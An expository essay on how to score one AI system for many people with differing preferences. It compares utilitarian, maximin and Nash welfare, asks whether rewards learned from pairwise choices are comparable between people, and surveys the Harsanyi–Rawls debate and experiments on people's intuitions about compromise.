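# Scoring an AI system that serves many people: utilitarian, maximin and Nash welfare, and whether learned rewards can be compared between people

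## What does it mean to score one AI system for many people?

Pluralistic alignment is the problem of making an AI system serve people whose preferences differ. A company that builds a chatbot usually releases one version of it, or a few, to users who disagree about politics, how blunt advice should be and when a request deserves a refusal. Scoring such a system means giving a single number for how well it serves all of them. One way is to start with a figure for each person and combine the figures by adding them up (the utilitarian score), taking the lowest (the maximin score), or multiplying people's gains together (the Nash score, after the mathematician John Nash). Economists and philosophers have long argued about such rules, but developers now use a newer source for the figures, estimating them statistically from people's choices between pairs of answers. It is far from obvious that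 one person's figure, estimated this way, means the same as another's.

### From choices to a trained system

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three further stages. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers that people have written. They then collect comparisons, in which a person sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. They use comparisons because most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many models, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the user prefers that response. When feedback is reduced to a pair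 like this, it shows which response the user preferred but not how much better it was.

The comparisons go into a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Fitting it requires an assumption about how choices arise, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model: the chance that a person picks response x over response y depends only on the difference between the person's utilities for the two, and rises with that difference along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. In symbols, with u(x) for the person's utility for x,

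$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

If the two utilities are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. An advantage of one unit raises it to 73 per cent, and an advantage of three units raises it to 95 per cent. Developers adjust the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The adjusted model's outputs are the learned rewards. Only differences between rewards affect the formula's predictions, so adding ten to every reward would not change them. The unit is also ambiguous, because it reflects both how reliably a person chooses and how much they care.

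In the last stage, the developers use the reward model to train the language model. The language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. A policy can therefore be random, answering each prompt with a lottery over responses. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model from the first stage, because the reward model has errors and a policy far from that model can score highly by producing responses that the reward model overrates. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

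The standard version pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward model to them. This is harmless for the question about the South African president, since disagreement there mostly comes from mistakes. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when people want different things, fitting a single reward is no longer just estimation but a way of combining preferences, with the trade-offs hidden in a statistical procedure.

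Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. Half the population values responses A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. In the pooled data every pair splits evenly, so a single reward model scores all three responses the same, and A or C may be picked by chance. If the developers instead record which half made each choice and learn a reward for each half, they can see that B is the only response that nobody values at 0. All three responses have the same total value, but the developers can now consider whether B is the better choice because it is a compromise.

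### One policy for everyone

"Pluralism" covers several other aims. Suppose a user asks whether the city should expand its car-free streets, an example from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026). A system could set out every position that people seriously hold: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep things as they are. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls this Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of acceptable views. Under what the paper calls steerable pluralism, the system would argue faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as the needs of people with limited mobility. Under distributional pluralism, it would give each answer about as often as the population does.

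Personalisation means fitting answers to the particular user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, because predicting one user's taste does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population.

Choosing one policy for everybody is a separate task from all of these, though the aims overlap. A response that lists three positions is still one response, and some users will welcome it while others will find it evasive. A system that answers at random in proportion to public opinion still follows one policy. A score can rank both approaches against the alternatives, and the fact that they are called pluralistic does not determine how high they should rank.

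Personalising everything would avoid the conflict, and sometimes that is sensible. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, compare it to a group that cannot agree on a restaurant and splits in two. But they also warn that separate systems may divide people needlessly, may conflict with one another, and are no use to a government that needs a single system for all its citizens.

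Personalisation has a deeper limit. When an answer to one person affects others, somebody still has to weigh their interests against each other. Baum (2020) illustrates this with self-driving cars in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. Driving faster suits a car's occupants but uses more energy and pollutes more. Baum cites an estimate that energy efficiency per mile varies by 13 per cent depending on how developers program the car. A car that learned its habits only from its occupants would be perfectly personalised but would ignore everyone else.

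### Utility, welfare and comparison

A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person, or for how strongly the person prefers it. These can differ, since someone may prefer a reply that praises a bad business plan and be worse off for having read it. Choices between responses are primarily evidence of what people prefer, and are evidence of what is good for them only to the extent that people prefer what is good for them.

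Ordinal information is only a person's ranking of the outcomes. For example, a resident, Ana, might rank exemptions first, broad expansion second and the present streets last. Cardinal information adds the size of the gaps between outcomes. Utilities of 10, 9 and 0 fit Ana's ranking, and so do 10, 1 and 0. She would hardly mind getting her second choice if its utility were 9, but she would mind a great deal if it were 1. A cardinal scale still has an arbitrary zero and unit, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do.

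A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one ranking or score of outcomes. The economist Kenneth Arrow used the term for rules that take in only people's rankings. Even with the same rankings, different rules can give different results. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues with 23 voters and three options, the Borda count, which awards points by position, ranks the options C, B, A. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places, ranks them A, B, C on the same ballots. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule based on rankings alone meets a short list of apparently mild conditions, including that no single person dictates the result. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way to avoid this problem is to give the rule richer information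 than separate rankings.

When benefits are measured as numbers, a welfare function can take into account how they are distributed among people. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both responses have an average of 2, but the first has a higher minimum and a higher product.

That example assumes that a 3 for one person is more than a 1 for another. Such a judgement is an interpersonal comparison, and it can concern levels or differences. "Ben is worse off than Ana if the streets stay as they are" compares levels. "Ben would lose more from the expansion than Ana would gain" compares differences, and someone could accept it without knowing which of them is better off overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* treats the two as separate assumptions, either of which can hold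 without the other. Some collective decisions need neither, since people can vote without anyone comparing their welfare. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) rejects a narrow reading of the claim that social choice always requires such comparisons as refuted, but defends a broader version.

### Training objective and yardstick

A welfare function can be used at two points in making an AI system. One is as a training objective, where it determines what the policy learns to do. Conitzer and colleagues sketch a method that fits a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, then simulates ratings for a representative sample of the people affected. A welfare function combines those ratings into the reward used in training. Zhong and colleagues estimate a separate reward for each party and look for the policy with the highest combined welfare, allowing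 for error in the estimates. According to *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), the behaviour of methods of this family depends strongly on the choice of welfare function.

As a yardstick, a welfare function compares systems that already exist, whatever their developers trained them to do. Sorensen and colleagues propose "jury-pluralistic" benchmarks, in which each member of a chosen jury has a function that rates responses and a welfare function merges the ratings. (Welfare functions have a further use in deciding whose feedback to collect, which *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) keeps apart from the question of how a policy serves each party.)

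A benchmark that adds up people's rewards needs a common scale, just as training does, because both trade one person's interests against another's. Suppose Ana's reward is 3 points higher under system P than under system Q, and Ben's is 2 points higher under Q. P then has the higher total by 1 point. If Ben's reward is measured in units half the size, his advantage under Q becomes 4 points and Q wins by 1 point, even though neither person's preferences have changed. If both had preferred P, no change of units could have reversed the result. The common scale matters when people disagree about which system is better, and those are the cases the benchmark is needed to settle.

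A benchmark also doesn't provide an independent scale. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that each juror's function could be a reward model trained for that juror. Any doubts about the units used in training would then apply to the benchmark too. They recommend checking against human annotators, but warn that the values people report may not be on the same scale either.

Both uses also leave open what receives the score. The benchmark formula of Sorensen and colleagues combines people's ratings of each response. Zhong and colleagues first average each party's reward over prompts and responses, then combine the averages. The order makes no difference to a sum, but it can change a minimum a lot. In the earlier example of a population split over A, B and C, a policy that tosses a coin between A and C gives each half ½ on average, the same as always choosing B. The minimum of the averages is therefore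 ½ for both policies. If the minimum is taken for each response instead, B still scores ½, but the coin toss scores 0 because someone always gets 0. Which method is right depends on whether it is fair for people to take turns being disappointed.

### Who counts, and for how much

All of this assumes a list of people. Baum separates three decisions, which are standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation (how to combine them). He argues that designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI, for the same reason that a democracy cannot use a vote to settle who may take part in its first vote. Standing is hard to decide for children, future generations and animals. Children under 15 make up about a quarter of humanity. Future generations may vastly outnumber the living, and nobody can ask them to compare two responses. Animals have interests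 but cannot report them.

Developers have often collected comparisons from whoever they could hire through an online labour platform. Conitzer and colleagues would rather draw a representative sample of the population an AI system will affect, perhaps with the methods used to select citizens' assemblies. They also ask whether everyone's judgments should count equally, as votes do in an election, or whether those of more experienced evaluators might count for more.

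The unit that counts may be a person or a group. Zhong and colleagues use "party" for either, and they describe giving parties equal weight as a normative choice. Suppose one group has 90 people and another has 10. If each person counts equally, the smaller group has a tenth of the weight. If each group counts equally, it has half, and splitting the larger group in two reduces that to a third, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that equal weighting is sensitive to how the groups are drawn. Adding a duplicate group can't lower the minimum score across groups, but the minimum doesn't reveal a badly served minority within a contented group unless someone separates that minority out. When many members of a group supply the choices, the group's reward is also already a blend of their preferences. How the groups are drawn therefore determines which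 comparisons between people are made explicitly in the welfare function and which are made implicitly when the rewards are fitted.

Once the people and their weights are fixed, we still have to decide whether the score should be the sum of people's utilities, the lowest of them, or the product of their gains. We also have to establish whether rewards learned from binary choices measure those utilities on a scale that different people share. A sum requires comparing differences in utility between people, and a minimum requires comparing levels, so the limits on what choices can reveal also limit which scores make sense. How much those limits matter depends on which score one has reason to want. For example, the model of Zhong and colleagues adds the same constant, fixed by assumption, to every party's reward to keep all the values positive. The constant cancels out of every comparison, so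 no number of choices could reveal it, yet changing it can change which policy has the highest Nash score.

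## How do the utilitarian, maximin and Nash scores differ?

Suppose a model can give two users one of three responses, and the users' rewards are already on a common scale. Response P is worth 10 to user 1 and 1 to user 2. Response Q is worth 6 and 4, and response R is worth 4.5 to each. With $u_i$ for person i's reward and $d_i$ for that person's baseline, the three scores are

$$\text{utilitarian: } \sum_i u_i \qquad \text{maximin: } \min_i u_i \qquad \text{Nash: } \prod_i (u_i - d_i)$$

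If the baseline is 0 for both users, each score puts a different response first.

| Response | User 1 | User 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| Q | 6 | 4 | 10 | **24** | 4 |
| R | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 20.25 | **4.5** |

Moving from P to Q costs user 1 four units and gives user 2 three, so the sum falls. The product depends on proportions instead. User 1 loses 40 per cent, but user 2's reward quadruples, and the product rises from 10 to 24. Going on to R costs user 1 a quarter of the reward and adds only an eighth to user 2's, so the product falls again. The minimum still rises, because it depends only on the worse-off user. It would favour R over Q even if Q were worth 1,000 to user 1. (Whether user 2's gain deserves that much weight is a moral question.)

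A policy may also choose among the responses at random. The winners in the table stay the same if developers score such a lottery by each user's expected reward. The sum for a lottery is an average of the sums for its responses, so it cannot exceed 11. No response gives user 2 more than 4.5, so no lottery can raise the minimum above that. If a policy replaces Q with P a fraction p of the time, the expected rewards become 6 + 4p and 4 − 3p, and their product is 24 − 2p − 12p², which is below 24 for any p above zero. Mixing in R also lowers the product, and the best lottery over P and R alone reaches about 21.3.

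### One family with a dial

The three scores belong to a single family, which Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, call alpha fairness. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, credits it to work by Mo and Walrand in 2000. With γ for the parameter, and positive rewards measured from a baseline of zero, it is

$$W_\gamma = \sum_i \frac{u_i^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma} \quad (\gamma \neq 1), \qquad W_1 = \sum_i \log u_i$$

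Setting γ to 0 gives the sum. At γ = 1 the first formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm replaces it. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so it ranks responses exactly as the Nash score does. As γ grows, the smallest reward has more influence on the score. At γ = 10, user 2's term already makes up 97 per cent of the score for Q, and in the limit the score ranks responses by their smallest reward.

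*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) interprets γ as a rate of exchange, in which a small gain for a worse-off person i makes up for a loss to a better-off person j that is $(u_j/u_i)^\gamma$ times as large. At response P, user 1's reward is 10 and user 2's is 1, so a gain of 0.01 for user 2 makes up for a loss to user 1 of 0.01 under the sum, 0.1 under the Nash score, and 1 at γ = 2.

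Chen and Hooker show a drawback of a higher γ in a simulated bank with a limited fund and applicants drawn from German credit records. An applicant's utility was the size of the loan times the predicted chance of repaying it. Maximising the sum of utilities gave older applicants a larger share of what they had asked for than younger applicants received, because their predicted chance of repayment was higher. Maximising the Nash score narrowed the gap between the age groups, but the bank granted a smaller share of the requested loans overall.

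In the table, P scores highest until γ reaches about 0.23, Q from there to about 5.7, and R above that. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.25 therefore changes the best policy from P to Q, and user 2's reward from 1 to 4. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) warn in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that small changes in the parameter can sometimes change the best policy dramatically. They propose computing a short list of policies such that, for every setting from the sum to the minimum, at least one achieves at least a chosen fraction of the best possible score. For a healthcare programme deciding whom to contact, three policies were enough when that fraction was 60 per cent. Staff must still choose a parameter, but they can first compare what each policy does for different age and education groups.

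Maximin scores rewards of (1, 5) and (1, 9) equally because both have a minimum of 1. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off person, then the next, and so on. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020) proves that once the family's parameter is extreme enough, the best solution is the leximin one.

Anyone comparing papers on this subject has to check how each labels the family, because the same letter can mean opposite things. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a model to write statements that small groups could endorse, and their α = 1 is the Nash score. For Zhong and colleagues, α = 1 is the utilitarian score. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) uses α for a different family, built from exponentials instead of powers:

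$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\alpha u_i}\right)$$

It also runs from the average to the minimum, but the Nash score is not a member.

| Work | Parameter | Utilitarian | Nash | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Hooker | α | 0 | 1 | ∞ |
| Bakker and colleagues | α | 0 | 1 | ∞ |
| Zhong and colleagues | α | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
| Kim and colleagues | p | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
| *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback* | α | 0 | none | −∞ |

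### Before or after averaging

A system's score depends on the formula, the parameter, and whether developers apply the formula to each answer or to each person's average reward. That last choice can reverse the ranking of systems under both Nash and maximin.

In the divided population of Zhong and colleagues, response A is worth (1, 0) to the two sides, B (0.5, 0.5) and C (0, 1). The compromise, B, has the highest product of any single response, 0.25. A coin toss between A and C has the same product when calculated from expected rewards, but the product of the actual rewards is always zero. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) uses the same rewards but makes the compromise worth very slightly less than 0.5 to each side. The coin toss then scores higher on expected rewards, while the compromise scores higher on actual outcomes.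 Fan, Peng and colleagues prefer to score outcomes, because otherwise a policy can count as fair when it is unfair every time it runs.

The same thing happens across prompts without any randomness. Suppose a model serves user 1 on one prompt, with rewards of (10, 0), and user 2 on another, with rewards of (0, 10). The product is 0 on each prompt, but the average rewards are (5, 5), which have a product of 25. A rival model that gives both users 4 on both prompts has a product of 16 either way. The first model therefore scores higher than its rival when developers use the average rewards, and lower when they score each prompt separately. The minimum ranks the models the same way, with 5 against 4 on the averages and 0 against 4 on each prompt.

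Published methods differ on this point. When they learn rewards and optimise welfare, Zhong and colleagues consider only policies that give one fixed answer to each prompt. This rules out the coin toss but allows turn-taking, because they average each party's reward over prompts before multiplying. Bakker and colleagues score one statement at a time, so a member's approval of the statement on railways does not offset their dislike of the one on taxes. Their system drafts 16 candidates on a question, predicts how much each group member would agree with each, and keeps the candidate with the highest welfare.

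In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) distinguish between applying a score at each step, over a whole episode, and to long-run averages. All three always favour the same policy if the score is a weighted sum, but otherwise they may favour different ones. Their example is a rota for three workers who handle toxic substances. A large dose in one day does immediate harm, a moderate total does harm over a month, and a low average does harm over years. A rota designed around one of these harms can neglect the others, so they argue for considering all three together.

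Chatbots plausibly raise a similar problem. A user may not mind one unhelpful answer if the next ten are good, but good answers later do little to make up for dangerous medical advice. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring outcomes when a single use is what matters, and scoring averages when people use a policy repeatedly and their rewards accumulate. Averaging is hard to defend if the people who lose on one prompt never send the prompts on which they would gain. In the turn-taking example, user 2 might send only the first kind of prompt and so get nothing.

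If developers want to reward taking turns, the system may need a memory. Fan and colleagues imagine an assistant that buys groceries for a household whose members like different desserts. To be fair over several weeks, it has to know who got their favourite last time.

Averaging over prompts can also make versions of the Nash score disagree. On a single prompt, the product of the users' rewards, its square root (for two users) and the sum of their logarithms all rank systems in the same order. But suppose one system gives both users a reward of 1 on one prompt and 9 on another, while a second system gives both users 4 each time. The square root of the product averages 5 for the first system and 4 for the second, while the sum of logarithms averages 2.2 for the first and 2.8 for the second. A benchmark described only as using "Nash welfare" could therefore rank either system higher.

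### Noise and the worst-off person

These calculations treat the rewards as known, but learned rewards contain errors, and these errors affect the three scores differently. Suppose 100 users get the same true reward from a system, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the 100 estimates is unbiased and has a standard deviation of only 0.1, because most of the errors cancel. The minimum is the estimate for the user whose reward the developers have underestimated the most, and on average it is about 2.5 below the true reward.

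This bias grows with the number of users, from about 0.6 for two to 1.5 for ten and 3.2 for a thousand. Surveying more users therefore makes the estimated minimum less accurate if the errors stay the same size, while collecting more comparisons from each user makes it more accurate.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same mechanism in audits that check whether a model works equally well for different groups. Common summaries of inequality, including the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, overstate the true differences, especially when some groups are small. Small groups are common, and in a widely used income dataset, many groups defined by race and ten-year age band contain only one person. The usual way to gauge uncertainty, resampling the data many times and recomputing the summary, adds noise of its own and can produce misleading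 intervals. When Lum and colleagues corrected for both sources of noise on a real dataset, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer did.

The bias in the estimated minimum depends on how precisely developers have measured each system, so it may not cancel when they compare systems. Suppose all 100 users get 5 from system X and 4 from system Y. The measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1 for X and 0.25 for Y, because Y has roughly sixteen times as many comparisons. The lowest estimate is then expected to be about 2.5 for X and 3.4 for Y, so Y looks better for the worst-off user even though every user is better off with X.

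Zhong and colleagues bound how much welfare a policy loses because its developers optimised estimated rewards instead of true ones. They prove that the bound shrinks at the same rate for all three scores as comparisons accumulate, by limiting the error for every party at once. This is reassuring about training with plentiful data, but the bound only covers the loss from choosing the wrong policy. The lowest estimated reward can still be biased as a figure to publish on a leaderboard.

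### When a gain is near zero

If one person gains nothing, the Nash score is zero, however much everyone else gains. *GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on a version of this score so that a response cannot score well by leaving either the user or the model with nothing. The score is the square root of the product of the user's welfare and a welfare figure assigned to the model itself.

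The Nash score multiplies people's gains, so it is zero if anyone gains nothing. That may be a sensible safeguard with two parties, but with a thousand users, all systems that leave even one person with no gain tie at zero. The score is also very sensitive to small changes in gains near zero. If one user's gain falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the product is divided by ten, just as it would be if the gain fell from 10 to 1, though the first change may be too small for anyone to notice or for developers to measure.

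Negative gains are a worse problem, because losses of 2 and 3 multiply to +6, while gains of 2 and 2 multiply to only +4. The product can therefore rank a system that harms both users above one that helps both. The logarithmic version avoids this only because it is undefined for negative gains. Strictly, then, a new model has no Nash score if it leaves even one user worse off than the baseline did, and few updates to a service with millions of users would leave nobody worse off.

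Estimation error makes the difficulty common even when nobody has really lost. If 100 users each truly gain 2, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 1, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one estimated gain is negative. Errors also bias the score among users whose estimates stay positive. If developers measure a true gain of 5 as 4 half the time and 6 the other half, averaging the logarithms is equivalent to treating the gain as 4.9, which is close. A true gain of 1.1, measured as 0.1 or 2.1 equally often, is treated as about 0.46. The score is therefore most sensitive to the users who gain least, whose contributions are also the least reliable.

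Developers can avoid zeros and negative numbers by adding a constant to everyone's reward, as Zhong and colleagues do. But in the table at the start of this section, adding 15 to every reward makes the product 400 for P, 399 for Q and about 380 for R, so P now ranks first, as it does under the sum. The larger the constant, the more closely the product's ranking follows the sum's, so a developer who adds a large one to be safe is in effect using the utilitarian score.

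*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback* mentions another remedy, which is to take each person's lowest reward as the baseline so that no gain is negative. But any response that is somebody's least favourite then scores zero. In the table, P is the worst response for user 2 and R is the worst for user 1, so both score zero and Q wins by default. The result also depends on which responses are on the list, since adding one that both users rank last would lower the baselines and make the scores of P and R positive again.

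The exponential family accepts negative rewards directly, and adding the same constant to everyone's reward never changes its ranking. Unlike the Nash score, however, it does not measure gains proportionally. Raising one person's reward from 1 to 2 doubles the Nash product, as does raising it from 10 to 20, while the effect on the exponential score depends on the number of units gained and the person's starting reward.

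## What reasons favour one score over another?

Even if developers knew everyone's utilities exactly, on a scale that meant the same for each person, they would still have to choose a score. In the earlier example, two users get (10, 1) from response P, (6, 4) from Q and (4.5, 4.5) from R. P has the highest sum, Q has the highest Nash score and R has the highest minimum. Whichever response is chosen, at least one user would have done better with another, and a good argument for a score should give that user a reason to accept the result.

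### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the sum in 1953. He imagined an observer who ranks societies without knowing which person they will be, with an equal chance of being each one. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, gave the example of a man who prefers capitalism because it makes him rich, whereas under socialism he would be a minor official at best. The man is expressing a personal preference, and he makes a moral judgement only if he chooses as though he might turn out to be anybody.

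With n people, the observer has a 1/n chance of being each of them, so the expected utility of an option is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i$$

This is the average, which ranks options exactly as the sum does for a given population. It comes to 5.5 for P, 5 for Q and 4.5 for R, so the observer picks P. (Harsanyi's other argument, from 1955, derives a weighted sum from axioms and needs no imagined observer.)

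Many people would hesitate here, because P carries a 50 per cent risk of ending up with 1, while Q guarantees at least 4. Harsanyi's answer is that the numbers already reflect a person's fear of bad results. They are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come from a person's choices between gambles. If someone is indifferent between a sure outcome and an even chance of two others, the utility of the sure outcome is halfway between the utilities of the other two. An observer who also avoids P out of caution therefore counts the caution twice.

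The philosopher John Rawls objected that such choices express people's attitudes to gambling, and that these attitudes have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that people take risks because of how much the prizes matter to them. He argued that someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must attach at least a thousand times as much utility to the $1,000 as to the $5.

That defence works only for utilities of this kind. If the numbers instead measured how good each response is for a person, an observer could be cautious about them without counting anything twice. The parameter γ in the earlier family of scores could then represent the observer's caution. It is 0 for Harsanyi's observer, 1 for one who uses the Nash score, and infinite for one who looks only at the minimum. Giving the observer an equal chance of being anyone makes the choice impartial, but it leads to the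 sum only with a further premise about what utility measures.

A deeper objection is that the observer accepts the risk of being user 2 in return for the chance of being user 1, but the real user 2 never had that chance and simply gets 1. A utilitarian can reply that user 2's interests counted as much as user 1's, and that user 1 would lose more than user 2 would gain in moving from P to Q. Rawls thought fairness required more than counting everyone's interests equally.

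### The claims of the worst off

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls also asked what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their social position, talents or interests. Unlike Harsanyi's observer, they have no probabilities to use. Rawls argued that they would judge each set of institutions by how it treats whoever does worst, partly because they would find it hard to justify a gamble on invented odds to their descendants. His resulting "difference principle" concerned people's shares of goods such as income and opportunity, so the maximin score, which compares utilities, is an adaptation of it.

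Harsanyi thought that looking only at the worst outcome was irrational even for one person. Suppose a New Yorker can choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Under the maximin rule, they should stay because the plane to Chicago might crash, however unlikely that is. Harsanyi also thought that no one could avoid using probabilities. When you choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins and getting $100 if the candidate loses, you show which result you consider at least as likely as the other. In the same way, people behind the veil of ignorance who look only at the worst position are acting as if they were almost certain to end up in it.

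This is a strong objection to maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, but Rawls also defended maximin as a criterion of fairness. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he called these "two very different things" and offered reasons for the criterion that do not depend on the rule. His book already contained one such reason, that society treats B merely as a means if it puts A's interests ahead of B's because A would benefit more. Harsanyi found this strained, since nobody is using B's body, abilities or property. He added that denying A something vital to give B a trivial benefit would be a worse case of the same wrong.

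Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed mainly about ideals rather than technical points of decision theory. He argues that Harsanyi's equal probabilities express an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls's refusal to use probabilities expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. If that is right, neither thought experiment can prove its score correct to someone who rejects the ideal behind it.

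The difference principle can also demand very large sacrifices. Harsanyi describes a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. The drug would let one patient, who is otherwise healthy, recover fully, or give the other, who has terminal cancer, a few more months to live. On Harsanyi's reading, the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient. Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which does not apply to how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi answered that a health service faces the same choice for hundreds of thousands of people.

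Harsanyi is right that the number of people cannot matter in itself. But institutions also differ from single decisions because they shape people's whole lives, and this difference matters for AI systems. A dull answer from a chatbot does not put someone among the worst-off members of society, so Rawls's reasons give little support to taking the minimum for each response. His reasons apply much better to a system that allocates housing or medical care. Even there, a high but finite γ would give the worst-off person a great deal of extra weight without making their claims absolute, which departs from maximin but keeps much of its appeal.

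Harsanyi did accept maximin as an approximation in problems such as setting income tax, because it depends much less than the utilitarian sum does on detailed comparisons of people's utilities.

### What bargainers would accept

The argument for the Nash score starts from negotiation. Suppose the two users must agree on a response, and both get 0 if they fail. User 1 proposes P and user 2 proposes Q. User 1 would get 6 instead of 10 by giving way, so should hold out only if the risk of a breakdown is below 40 per cent. User 2 would get 1 instead of 4, so should hold out up to a risk of 75 per cent. User 1 is less willing to risk a breakdown and gives way. If user 2 then proposes R, user 2 would lose only 11 per cent of what they asked for by accepting Q, while user 1 would lose 25 per cent by accepting R. This time user 2 gives way, and they settle on Q.

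In this model of haggling, which goes back to the economist Frederik Zeuthen, the person with the smaller proportional loss concedes. The proposal with the larger product therefore wins. User 1's loss from accepting Q is smaller than user 2's loss from accepting P when

$$1-\frac{6}{10} < 1-\frac{1}{4}, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad 6\times 4 > 10\times 1$$

John Nash derived the same product in 1950 from general conditions on a reasonable agreement. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, treat it as a formal version of contractualism, which bases moral rules on what people could agree to. They also favour it because a small group with extreme preferences has less influence on a product than on a sum. A utilitarian could answer that, if the utilities are comparable, an extreme preference is just a very strong interest. The bargaining argument is most convincing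 when people are free to walk away and the system needs their cooperation.

Bargaining power can be unjust, though. Someone who would do well without a deal can demand more from it, while someone with nothing to fall back on may have to accept little. The Nash score likewise takes inequality as given when its baseline is an existing model that serves one group well and another badly. Moore and colleagues play down this difficulty on the grounds that estimating the fallback's value to each person is much like estimating the value of any other option. That addresses how to measure the baseline but leaves open whether it is just.

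A better reply is to measure gains from a fair starting position instead of the actual one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) takes this possibility from contractarian philosophy. But someone must decide what is fair before the bargaining begins, and the Nash product cannot be used to decide that.

### What people choose when asked

Moore and colleagues generated thousands of small problems and tested people on a sample of them, whereas philosophers often defend these rules with a few carefully chosen examples. Participants read that a health department wanted advice on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size, and they had to pick the "best compromise". The proposals would shorten waits for appointments, shorten journeys, lengthen lives or cut the cost of a medical visit, depending on the scenario. In one scenario, a proposal saves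 the groups $1, $101 and $101 per visit, and another saves every group $51. The first has the higher sum, 203 against 153, but the second has the higher product, 132,651 against 10,201. The third proposal has a lower sum and a lower product than either.

The main, "focused" scenarios used only outcomes of 1, 51 and 101. The two rules disagreed in 162 of these 19,657 scenarios (0.8 per cent). When outcomes could be any whole number from 1 to 101, the rules disagreed about 17 per cent of the time. So the choice of score often makes no difference, but how often depends heavily on the options available.

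Each of the four conditions had 102 participants. One group saw only the numbers. Along with the numbers, a second group saw a bar chart in which a proposal's total area represented its sum, a third saw a three-dimensional chart in which a proposal's volume represented its product, and the fourth saw both charts. All participants had passed a test of reading such charts, which about four in five applicants failed. Their answers to the focused scenarios were as follows.

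| | No chart | One or both charts |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules disagree:** Nash answer | 54% | 67–76% |
| **Rules disagree:** utilitarian answer | 17% | 11–18% |
| **Rules disagree:** remaining proposal | 29% | 12–16% |
| **Rules agree:** answer favoured by both | 42% | 64–76% |

Guessing would have produced each answer a third of the time, so participants chose the utilitarian answer less often than chance. They preferred the Nash answer more strongly when shown charts, even though one of the charts displays the sum. Moore and colleagues found the same trend in the random scenarios.

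Without charts, however, participants chose the Nash answer more often when the rules disagreed than when both recommended it, which would be strange if they were working out products. Moore and colleagues doubt that people multiply in their heads but leave open what people do instead.

Participants may have preferred the Nash answer because they like equal shares. With only 1, 51 and 101 available, the proposal with the higher sum has the lower product only when it gives one group 1 and the others 101, and the alternative gives everyone 51. The Nash answer is then also the equal one and has the highest minimum. Moore and colleagues tested the sum minus a penalty for inequality, and participants preferred the Nash answer whenever the two differed. But at two moderate settings of the penalty they never differed, so the experiment cannot distinguish the Nash rule from a moderate dislike of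 inequality. Participants did prefer the Nash answer to the maximin one where those two conflicted.

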